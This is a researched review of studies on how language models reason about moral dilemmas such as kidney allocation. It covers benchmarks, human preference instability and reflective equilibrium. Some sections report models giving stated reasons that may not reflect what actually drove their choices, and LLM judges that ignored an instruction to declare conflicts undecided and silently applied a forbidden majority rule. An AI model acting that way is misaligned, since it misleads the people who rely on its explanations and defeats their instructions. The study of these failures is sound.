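The scenarios were easier than real life because they left out most of what didn't matter. Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than humans at picking them out. Kidney comparisons also contain very little irrelevant detail, since they give only a few features for each of two patients. A surgeon has to find those features in a patient's file, where a model that argues well from a list may overlook a note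 about an elderly parent at home.

### Predicting verdicts and reasoning well

For a while, researchers mostly tested a model's moral ability by checking how often its verdicts matched human ones. The best-known model from that period is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and co-authors trained on crowdsourced moral judgements and first described in 2021.

Kilov and colleagues object that predicting verdicts is a different skill from reasoning. For example, many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller, so a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat this mistake, and it would not be good at mathematics. Kilov and colleagues think Delphi models common moral intuitions without showing the competence that moral reasoning requires. They also describe research in which language models achieved "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets but changed their verdicts when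 the researchers reworded a question without altering its moral content.

It's hard to say which popular moral verdicts are mistaken because, unlike in mathematics, there is no ground truth to check them against. A teacher can prove that 6 divided by a half is 12, but nobody can prove in the same way that respondents undervalue waiting time. Researchers can still check whether a model's justification identifies who would be affected and whether its conclusion follows from its reasons.

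*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, takes this approach. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote a list of at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). A list for the kidney case might add points if an answer mentions that A would lose more years of life, and deduct points if it suggests that the surgeon falsify the waiting list. A second language model then checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

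The lists are meant to be neutral about the verdict. To check this, expert philosophers wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. This suggests that reasoning can be graded without an agreed answer. The lists are also demanding, since philosophers doing their best in 500 words got only about half of a perfect score.

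The team tested 14 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families and graded their thinking traces, the text a model writes before its final answer.

| What the criteria cover | Average share satisfied | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 52.7% | 69.1% (Qwen3-235B) | 32.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6% | 71.0% (Qwen3-30B) | 32.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) |
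| Weighing considerations logically | 47.9% | 65.1% (Qwen3-235B) | 26.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1% | 71.1% (GPT-5 mini) | 27.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 85.5% (GPT-5 mini) | 72.0% (GPT-oss-120b) |

The models were good at avoiding harmful advice and weakest at weighing considerations against each other, which is most of what a kidney decision requires. Their scores were almost unrelated to their results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Some of the variation in scores may come from how much text the graders could see. Companies with closed models usually release only a summary of the thinking trace, while the two Qwen3 models are open. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family, possibly because they write out steps that a larger model can skip.

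In a smaller set of 150 scenarios, models had to reason under a named moral theory. Under Scanlon's contractualism, scores ranged from 41.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72% for Qwen3-235B. If a hospital had told a model to test its decision against A's strongest objection, the quality of the result would have depended heavily on which model the hospital used.

Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. An open-ended answer has to be selective, so a model may leave out considerations that it could identify. They gave models the same task as the experts, which was to write the list of criteria. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of what the human lists contained, compared with 71% for its ordinary answers. GPT-5.4's lists covered 88%, compared with 68% for its ordinary answers. They also report that 44% of the human lists broke the benchmark's rule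 that criteria should be general, and that rewriting the lists to follow it raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

This is good evidence that the models know which considerations are relevant, but much weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the human lists even though its ordinary answers scored only 54%. If a model that small does so well, the test probably can't separate good moral reasoners from poor ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations shows knowledge, and that organising them into a sound answer is a further ability.

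They also found that the models' lists contained more than twice as many unique considerations as the human lists, even on 100 dilemmas selected to favour the humans. GPT-5.4, one of the 11 models compared, also helped determine which considerations were unique. Its own lists had the highest ratio of unique considerations relative to the humans' lists, at 4.4 to 1, while the next highest was 2.9 to 1.

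Language models may be unreliable graders of other models. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options, a compromise and a way of reframing the problem, to each of 307 two-sided dilemmas. People chose one of the added options 60% of the time when a human had written them and 62% when GPT-5 had. Fifteen language models chose one 41% of the time when a human had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The human and GPT-5 options belonged to different dilemmas, so the models' 41-point gap may have another cause, but it is large enough to take seriously given that the gap for people was only 2 points.

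### How models choose between kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put the questions from earlier kidney studies to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The first 14 questions came from McElfresh and colleagues and described patients by age, drinking and dependents. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. They were much less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer the patient with fewer.

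The models also answered more consistently than people did. Across these questions, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. Dickerson and colleagues argue that this consistency hides reasonable disagreement, because a hospital that consults one model many times will keep getting the same side of a contested question.

The next test used the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' kidney exchange study. Models and people agreed on which two profiles ranked highest and which two ranked lowest, but many models prioritised light drinking over youth, while people on the whole did the reverse. People's preference for youth was weak, however. According to the scores that Freedman and colleagues fitted, people would choose a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker over a healthy 70-year-old light drinker about 60% of the time, so a model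 that picks the older patient agrees with about four people in ten.

Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever else was true. They would choose a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had skin cancer over a 70-year-old who hardly drinks and has no other major illness, although the fitted human scores give the older patient a 66% chance of being chosen. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash were just as inflexible about drinking. In a set of deliberately contested cases, most models often sided against the human majority, giving more weight to life-years and working hours and less to waiting time.

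Dickerson and colleagues then let the models flip a coin. In an earlier study by McElfresh and colleagues, people given that option used it in about 30% of their answers. The models hardly ever used it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which flipped most often, was well below the human rate. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

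Finally, the team fine-tuned four small open models by training them further on 3,960 choices by 132 people. They then tested how well the models predicted ten more choices by each person.

| Model | Two options: before | Two options: after | With coin flip: before | With coin flip: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
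| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Small neural network | – | 77% | – | 67% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Before fine-tuning, the models barely beat guessing when there were two options. Afterwards, the best of them did about as well as a decision tree, a far smaller model that people can read. The fine-tuned models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where people did.

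Fine-tuning of this kind repeats Delphi's approach on a small scale. The training examples contained choices but no reasons. If a hospital asked a fine-tuned model for a justification, the model would still write a fluent one, but the experiment does not show whether the reasons it gave would be consistent with its new choices.

### Responsible patients and random choices

The study by Hosseini and colleagues, which shares three authors with the kidney study by Dickerson's team, compares models' moral judgements with what they do next. It uses a scenario in which two patients need a kidney and differ only in that one has a harmful habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without a thinking trace, for a total of 19 configurations. They compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study by Chan and co-authors.

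| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient responsible for the habit? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| For the organ failure? (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| For not being selected? (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Would it be unfair to decide on the basis of the habit? (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Is it the patient's own fault if the kidney goes to the other? (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| Share who would decide randomly | about 29% | 83% |

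About 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit. The models mostly chose at random, although they held patients responsible for their habits as much as people did. Hosseini and colleagues call this the judgment-consequence gap. But Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to the patient with the habit about 20% of the time, which very few people did.

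The table makes the gap look a bit clearer than it is, because the first three rows and the last three come from different scenarios. The scenarios with the kidney choice also varied whether the patient could have known about the risk. This hardly changed people's answers, but it changed the models' answers a lot. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.07 if the patient had known the risk and 2.08 if the patient had no way of knowing. So in a third of these cases, the models had no judgement of responsibility to ignore, because they did not hold the patient responsible for the illness.

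The gap remains in the fairest comparison, which uses only patients who knew the risk. The models' rating of 5.07 is close to the human average of 5.17, but the models chose the patient without the habit only 24% of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues also say that reasoning widens the gap. In the seven models they tested with and without a thinking trace, the trace raised the ratings of responsibility for the illness and for missing out on the kidney. It also raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88%, but two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, account for most of that rise. The other five rarely favoured the patient without the habit, with or without the trace.

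### Why one study finds coin flips and the other doesn't

Models almost never flipped a coin in one kidney study but chose randomly five times out of six in the other. The wording of the option explains little of this difference. When Hosseini and colleagues changed "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" for five of their models, those models chose it 74% of the time, down from 79%. They chose "decline to choose" only 59% of the time, so they seem to favour giving an equal chance more than avoiding a choice.

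The difference in models is a more likely explanation. The first study's models include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the second study tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, and it was the model most sensitive to the wording of the third option.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the cases. In the first study, patients differed in age, health or dependents, which gave a model acceptable grounds for a choice. In the second, they differed only in a habit that might make one patient blameworthy. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because three of the 14 questions in the first study also described patients who differed only in how much they drank, and the models reliably picked the lighter drinker when they had to choose.

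One sentence in the newer scenarios may explain more. It says that the patient has stopped drinking, is unlikely to relapse and can expect to live as long as the other patient. Without that sentence, a model can treat drinking as a sign that the transplant will do less good, but once it is included, blame is the only reason left to count drinking against the patient. A result in the appendix to Dickerson and colleagues' study fits this reading. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, three models began to flip coins consistently on one or two questions, all of them about patients who differed only in drinking. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving the same models the same patients with and without the sentence about their prospects.

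How researchers ask a question also affects models' answers on topics other than kidneys. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing two values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time. In concrete dilemmas, some Mistral models almost always did so, while Llama models mostly chose a side. Answering "Depends" implies that more facts are needed, whereas a coin flip settles the decision. A rate of indecision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what question the models were asked.

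### Did the stated reason make the difference?

Models that chose randomly usually gave a principled reason. Hosseini and colleagues collected 450 written explanations from five models. In 279 cases, a model had rated the patient highly responsible but still chose randomly. In 97% of those cases, the explanation acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment. The researchers conclude that the models deliberately avoid basing the decision on responsibility.

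The models' written explanations are weaker evidence than they appear. A program sorted them by keywords, and almost any defence of a random choice will mention fairness. The two GPT models' thinking traces were hidden, so the only explanations available from them were written for a reader. The choice blindness experiments also showed that people can give fluent reasons that had no part in their choice, and the same may be true of the models.

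A better test is to change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the written reasoning mentions the change. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic, 2025) is about this problem. Neither of the kidney studies ran the full test, but both changed the input and looked at whether the answer changed, and the results don't fit the stated reasons very well.

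- When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. A belief in equal treatment shouldn't depend on whether the model has just answered some other questions.
- The models chose the patient without the habit 24% of the time if the other patient had known the risk, and 7.5% of the time if that patient couldn't have known. Blame therefore did affect some choices, though possibly in models that didn't claim to set it aside.
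- When Dickerson and colleagues described the second patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preference in five of the 14 questions and GPT-4o in one.
- In fresh conversations, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health. Both picked whichever one the question called Patient A.

The last result resembles the case of the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right. If someone had asked Llama to defend its choice, it could have cited the patient's youth in one case and sobriety in the other. Each reason would have sounded sensible, and a reader who saw only one case could not have known that the label made the difference. The effect also appears outside decisions about kidneys. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and co-authors in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%,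 even in fairly clear cases.

*MoReBench* does not establish that thinking traces reveal a model's reasons more faithfully than final answers do. Models with better traces tended to give better final answers, with a correlation of 0.47 after correcting for length and 0.21 before. With only 14 models, the 0.47 could be chance. Even a perfect correlation would show only that models that write better traces also write better answers, not that a trace contains whatever decided the answer.

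This matters most to patient A if something has gone wrong. If the model chose B because B came first on the form, the hospital won't find the error by examining the model's argument about B's dependents, however closely. It would have to swap the order of the patients and ask again.

### Is it a mistake to disagree with the public?

Both kidney studies measure models against the answers of ordinary people. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State news article about the first study, notes that those people had no specified medical training. Without a ground truth, differing from the majority doesn't by itself make a model wrong.

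Whether a model's justification holds up depends on what the model is for. A model that chooses randomly 83% of the time, when 29% of people do, is inaccurate if a hospital wants to know what the public thinks. But if the hospital wants advice, the public's answer is one consideration among several. Bunnik argues that policy should not penalise patients for their habits even though the public wants it to, and on that view most of the newer models got the smoking case right. Hosseini and colleagues say they mean to describe the difference, not to endorse either side.

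Some of the models' behaviour is bad under any moral theory, such as favouring whichever patient is labelled A. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference for patients with fewer dependents might be defensible, but its choices in those questions changed with the order of the patients, which suggests that it was not following a settled principle. Researchers can find such faults without knowing which patient should get the kidney.

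Partial agreement with a model can also be dangerous in practice. Hosseini and colleagues imagine a doctor who agrees with a model that a patient is responsible for their illness, and assumes that the model's recommendation will follow from that judgement as her own would. She may not notice that the model has applied a different principle to get from the judgement to the recommendation. A written reason helps if she reads it, since "responsibility should not affect treatment" is the step she would want to dispute.

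The random choice needs a justification as well. Suppose two patients have the same prospects, and one of them smoked for years knowing the risk. The non-smoker loses the draw and asks why she had only an even chance. The hospital could answer that both patients stand to lose the same thing and that doctors shouldn't punish people for past behaviour. She might reply that she wants people to bear the consequences of risks they knowingly took, and that this isn't punishment. Philosophers disagree about who is right, and a language model can argue either side well. The hospital still has to choose a side and apply the same reasoning to the next patient.

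## How can a model be checked when no answer is known to be right?

There is no list of right answers to check a kidney model against, so researchers usually measure its held-out accuracy, which is how often it correctly predicts a person's answers to questions it wasn't trained on. This makes the person's own answers the standard, but people often answer the same question differently on another day.

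### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies, with 52 participants, repeated three easy comparisons and three hard ones. Participants gave their usual answer to the easy ones at least 99% of the time and to the hard ones 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people answered all six the same way every time. Accidental clicks explain little of this variation, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change fewer than 2% of them. People didn't seem to be rushing either, since on the hard comparisons, answers that differed from a person's usual one took 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 or 10 seconds for the rest.

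In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with many more people. They recruited 1,410 participants for five sessions and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features: child dependents, life-years gained, drinking, violent crimes, obesity, working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would not recognise them. Most features favoured the same patient in the two easiest of these comparisons, while the advantages were split about evenly in the other four.

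Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Participants who considered more features were also less consistent.

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on two measures: how steadily they answered the repeated comparisons, and how well models fitted to their separate sessions agreed. On both measures, 147 people were in the steadier half and 153 were in the less steady half. A Bradley-Terry model with a small neural network for its scores had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. The gap was only 5 points for a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model, but that model pooled everyone's answers and predicted all the groups worse.

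Erratic people are, unsurprisingly, harder to predict, but a gap of 16 points means that a tool could work well for one surgeon and badly for her colleague. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would not notice the difference.

### A change of mind or noise?

A participant who sees the same comparison six times might pick one patient the first three times and the other the last three. She may have changed her mind, but someone who tossed a coin each time would also produce this pattern about 3% of the time, so a large study will probably contain a few such switches by luck.

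Asking her again would show whether the switch lasted, but not why it happened. The 196 participants with the steadiest answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired and fallen back on the feature they cared about most, or that they may have worked out what they valued by making many choices, which psychologists call preference construction. A hospital would want to use the earlier answers if people were tired and the later ones if they had thought the matter through, but the choices look the same in both cases.

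Choices can at least show that people's answers vary by more than random noise. If people followed a fixed rule with random mistakes, a model fitted to their first session would predict their answers equally well the next day and the next week. For the least steady group, the model's errors increased with the number of questions since fitting, for three of the four sessions that the team used to fit it. Some people's rules therefore probably changed, though boredom could have caused this as well as reflection.

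To tell these apart, researchers have to collect more than choices. They could show a surgeon two of her conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by and why. They could also repeat the question after she has slept. If she returns to her earlier answer whenever she is rested, tiredness is the likely cause of the change. If she keeps the new answer and says that she had been counting waiting time twice, once for itself and once as a sign of urgency, she has probably changed her mind for a reason.

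### The ceiling on accuracy

Response instability limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a comparison with probability $p$, independently each time she sees it. Two of her answers will agree if both are usual or both are unusual:

$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If her two answers to the same comparison agree 82% of the time, the probability $p$ that she gives her usual answer is 0.9, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, and no model can do better on such comparisons. A model that reaches 88% is therefore nearly as good as possible, although it seems to get about one answer in eight wrong.

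The 90% figure is exact only if every comparison is equally unstable. If she always gives the same answer to 64% of the comparisons and tosses a coin for the rest, her answers still agree 82% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is also 82%. An average agreement of 82% therefore means that the best possible accuracy is between 82% and 90%.

The kidney studies report "stability", which is easy to confuse with agreement. Stability is the share of a person's answers that match her usual one, so it estimates $p$ directly. A stability of 80% means a ceiling of about 80%, and applying the formula to it would wrongly give 89%. The estimate is slightly too high because researchers identify the usual answer from the same few answers. Someone who answers a question six times by tossing a coin will seem about 66% stable on average, not 50%. The error is much smaller for people with clearer preferences,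 and someone whose true figure is 80% will seem about 81% stable.

The calculation also assumes that answers vary at random. If a surgeon changes her mind for good halfway through ten sessions, she will seem only 50% stable, but a model that knows the date could predict every answer.

Researchers also can't judge a model tested on ordinary comparisons by a ceiling measured on comparisons chosen for their difficulty. Cousins and colleagues' best models predicted about 90% of people's choices in data collected by Boerstler's team, which is higher than the 86% to 88% stability on the hard comparisons. That would be impossible if both figures described the same questions, but Cousins and colleagues had removed the repeated comparisons. Most of the remaining ones had randomly chosen features, so many were easy.

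How good 90% accuracy is depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard comparisons. Suppose people asked the same question twice give the same answer 99% of the time on easy comparisons and 87% of the time on hard ones. If 70% of random comparisons are easy, the ceiling on accuracy is about 95%, and a model with 90% accuracy is missing something. If only 30% are easy, the ceiling is about 91%, and the same model is almost as accurate as it can be. Researchers should repeat a random sample of comparisons to find out which ceiling applies.

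A similar ceiling applies when a model predicts a group's average rating. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates this ceiling for ratings of how authentic images look. The researchers randomly split 25 raters into two groups, compared the groups' averages, and repeated this 20 times. They used the agreement between the groups to estimate how closely a perfect model could match the average. Adding raters raises the ceiling because it makes the average more stable, but it doesn't make any rater more certain. A hospital's model could therefore predict average opinion very well even if individual raters keep changing their minds.

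### Simulated people and decisive questions

Even a model that reaches the ceiling may use a different rule from the person it predicts. One check is to simulate people who follow known rules and see whether the model recovers those rules. The model by Cousins and colleagues usually did. Recovering a simulated rule doesn't show that a real surgeon uses it, but a failure is more informative because a method that misses a known rule can't be trusted to find an unknown one in her answers.

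The test should also check whether the fitting method finds rules that aren't there. A researcher could simulate a surgeon who uses a plain weighted sum but departs from it as often as real people do. If the fitted model includes a cut-off below which she ignores life-years, the method has mistaken noise for a rule. Any cut-offs in a model fitted to a real surgeon's choices would then be doubtful too.

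Boerstler and colleagues used a simulated person as a control in another way. They fitted a separate model to each session of each real participant and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person agreed only about 80% of the time. Models of a simulated person who always followed one rule agreed only 88% to 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule precisely. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same real person might therefore have appeared even if participants had never changed their rules.

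The same study found that models of two different people agreed 73% to 75% of the time, so participants' judgements seemed only slightly more similar across their own sessions than between people. The comparison is a little unfair because each between-person model used all of a participant's sessions, while each within-person model used only one and so contained more error.

A more direct way to test a real person is to ask questions on which rival models disagree. For patients C and D, the weighted sum gives D, who has three dependents, a 62% chance of being chosen, while the rule that ignores how many dependents a patient has gives D 38%. A single answer is weak evidence because both rules allow either choice. If the answers are independent, a researcher would need about 43 pairs like this one to tell the rules apart with 95% reliability.

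Better questions reduce that number. If D has five dependents, the weighted sum gives D an 82% chance, while the other rule still gives 38%, so about a dozen such pairs would be enough. The researcher should choose these pairs and write down each model's predictions before the surgeon answers.

This check can only compare models that somebody has thought of. The surgeon may follow a third rule that agrees with one of them on all twelve pairs. She may also think differently about unusual patients, since five dependents are hard to overlook, and then her answers would be weak evidence of how she decides in ordinary cases.

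### Asking people about their own models

Researchers can also compare the fitted weights with the weights people report. Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who completed all five sessions to score and rank the eight features, and invited them to describe their strategy in words. They compared the scores with each feature's share of the fitted model's predictions. Surprisingly, the gap was largest for the people with the steadiest answers, though the difference between groups was borderline significant. These people seemed to decide by very few features but reported that many mattered. The rankings and written descriptions showed no significant difference between groups.

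When a person's stated reasons don't match the model's weights, either could be wrong. Suppose a surgeon says that waiting time matters, but the model gives it almost no weight. She may have misreported her reasons, as people often do. Or she may use waiting time only to choose between patients who are otherwise equal, which random comparisons almost never include. A researcher could find out by asking her to choose between patients who differ only in waiting time.

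The check is more useful for finding weights that point the wrong way. If the surgeon says that obesity shouldn't count against anyone, but her choices consistently penalise it, she has either a bias she would want to correct or a medical reason she forgot to mention. If her report and the model agree, they may still both be wrong. She may have reported the reasons surgeons are supposed to have, and the model may have given weight to those features only because they were correlated with whatever really influenced her.

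She could also look at the whole model and say whether she accepts it. Given the choice blindness experiments, her approval alone would be weak evidence that the model describes her accurately. A fairer test would be to show her two unlabelled models, her own and a decoy with altered weights, along with the patients each would have chosen last year. If she accepts the decoy just as readily, her approval of her own model is little evidence that it is accurate.

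Seeing the model may also change her judgments. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes John Rawls's remark that someone who meets an appealing account of justice may revise their judgments to fit it. Such a revision would spoil a test of whether the model described her past choices. But if the hospital wants to know which rule she is prepared to defend, it should welcome the revision, provided she has thought about the rule and hasn't just deferred to the computer.

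### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls described a method for this kind of revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with her considered judgments, which are those she made when she was calm, well informed and not in a position to gain. She looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she considers the arguments and revises whichever seems less credible, and she continues until her principles and judgments fit together.

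Suppose the model shows that a surgeon gives all parents the same extra priority, however many children they have. She is then asked to choose between a patient with one child and a patient with five, and feels strongly that the patient with five should come first. She could change the rule to account for the number of children, or keep it and decide that her reaction was sentimental. A colleague might then argue that any extra priority for parents treats childless patients as worth less. If she is convinced, she may remove dependents from the model altogether, although they had influenced hundreds of her choices.

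If the surgeon only smoothed out small inconsistencies in her original judgments, philosophers would call the result a narrow reflective equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant facts, such as how children fare after losing a parent. A preference model fitted to considered answers resembles the narrow kind, because nobody has asked the surgeon to consider an argument. The model finds a rule that matches most of her answers and treats the exceptions as noise.

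Rawls would also leave out judgments that a person makes hesitantly. An Encyclopedia.com entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, lists judgments that aren't stable over time among those to drop. This is a problem for kidney models because people are least stable when a comparison is close, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that close comparisons reveal the most about how a person trades features off. Almost everyone agrees on the easy comparisons, so those answers are little help in estimating the weights. Flanigan and Si's simulations showed that discarding undecided answers can also distort the weights.

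Some philosophers object to the filter for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. If she drops every hesitant judgment, she will lose the ones that might have led her to better principles. A surgeon's wavering answers may likewise come from a value she hasn't yet worked out, so it seems better to discuss them with her than to delete them.

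A hospital must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Norman Daniels argued that a background theory should rest on different judgments from those that suggested the principle it supports. Similarly, if the weights come from a surgeon's choices, those choices can't also prove that the weights are right. If she favours parents, she needs separate support, such as evidence that their children would suffer without them and a reason why the transplant system should respond to that harm.

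### Is endorsement evidence of the right answer, or part of it?

Suppose the surgeon has considered every argument she can find and still endorses the model. Philosophers disagree about what her endorsement shows.

Moral realists think that some answers are right whether or not anyone would endorse them after reflection. On this view, endorsement is at best evidence. Careful reflection makes it more reliable, but it can still be wrong. If two surgeons reflect equally carefully and one counts dependents while the other doesn't, at least one of them has made a mistake, unless both rules are permissible. A realist would also want some reason to believe that reflection leads people towards the truth, since a coherent set of prejudices might survive any amount of it.

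Constructivists think a moral answer is right partly because people would accept it under suitable conditions, such as being informed, impartial and willing to treat others as equals. They disagree about whose acceptance matters. If everyone affected counts, as Scanlon's theory suggests, a surgeon's own reflection isn't enough to make a rule right, because patient A may have a reasonable objection that the surgeon never thought of.

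Realists and constructivists can test a model in largely the same way. No real surgeon is fully informed or impartial after an hour with a questionnaire, so a constructivist should also treat her endorsement as evidence, though of what people would accept under better conditions rather than of an independent moral fact. Both sides have reason to give her more information, ask again when she is rested, and have her talk to people who disagree. If reflection stopped changing people's judgements, a realist could still say that everyone was wrong, but a constructivist who believed the conditions had been ideal could not.

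Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, note that Rawls was willing to set moral truth aside and study the moral views people hold or would hold. They suggest that reflective equilibrium may be best understood as a way to gain moral understanding and become able to justify one's convictions to others. This modest aim suits a hospital. A surgeon who has worked through the objections to counting dependents will be able to give patient A reasons, even if philosophers never settle whether moral facts exist.

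### Review by other people

Experts can find faults that the surgeon would miss. A kidney specialist might notice that the model counts obesity twice, once as a feature and again through its effect on life-years. A lawyer might notice that postcodes stand in for race. But experts often share training and interests, and they have no special authority on how much having dependents should count. In the surveys Bunnik reviews, health professionals and the general public ranked principles differently.

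A hospital could instead invite members of the public to hear the evidence, question experts and discuss the rule for several days. They would know more than survey respondents who spent a few seconds on each choice, and patients among them could raise objections that no surgeon had considered. The result would still depend on whom the hospital invited and how it explained the problem, and confident speakers could sway the rest. The panel might also reject a model that describes the surgeon accurately, because it disagrees with her.

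Reviewers can also disagree with a person even when they apply the same rule. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, studied people who had compared pairs of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then given an overall verdict. The team's rule was that one answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When the team applied this rule to a person's own scores, it contradicted that person's verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When they used the average of three other people's scores instead, it contradicted the verdict in 28.8%. A panel that adopted a surgeon's principles but judged the patients for itself might therefore often reach different decisions from the surgeon's.

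### Values that an evaluator fills in silently

Any reviewer who works from a list of criteria also needs to know how to resolve conflicts between them. Pan and colleagues give the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in a few words. If the first answer's two qualities have weights of 0.35 each and the second answer's have 0.15 each, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. The list allows both sets of weights, so it doesn't determine a winner. If an evaluator picks a winner without stating the weights they assumed, Pan and colleagues call this a silent value completion.

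They tested this with language models that act as judges, which developers often use to grade other models. The researchers told the judges which answer was better on each of five criteria. They instructed them to declare the case undecided whenever the criteria conflicted, and forbade going by the majority. Six open models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off where they had it, handled every clear case correctly but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the answers. That answer was always the one that was better on more criteria, so the outputs followed the majority rule that the researchers had forbidden.

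Turning on reasoning almost eliminated the problem in a related test, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a value that the instructions leave out. When GPT-6.1-sol was given the answers themselves but no rule for conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of conflicting cases. In 119 of those, it didn't state the assumption that decided the result. With an explicit rule, it never named a winner in these cases.

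A kidney policy has the same gap if it lists life-years, dependents and waiting time as factors but doesn't say how to weigh them. Suppose patient A would gain more years of life, but patient B has more dependents and has waited longer. The policy doesn't decide between them, so an ethics committee or a language model that confidently picks B has added its own weighting.

The hospital may not need an exact weight to settle the case. With the invented weights of 0.10 per life-year and 0.15 per year waited, B comes first whenever a dependent counts for more than 0.10. People who accept those two weights therefore only have to agree that a dependent counts for more than one life-year, not that its weight is exactly 0.50. If some of them think dependents should count for nothing, their shared values don't decide the case, and the hospital should say which further assumption it has made.

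Pan and colleagues recommend checking separately whether the stated values support the verdict, whether the evaluator has declared any added assumption, and whether the verdict matches the judgment of the person it is meant to reflect. They also tried using comparisons to find the range of weights that a person would accept. Asking each of 80 people up to four questions produced a consistent range for 78 of them and allowed 110 more decisions. Of the 106 new decisions that could be checked against a clear verdict, 16 (15%) were wrong, compared with 0.7% of the decisions that needed no weights. High accuracy on clear cases is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on cases where the weights matter.

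### Does the model measure what it is supposed to?

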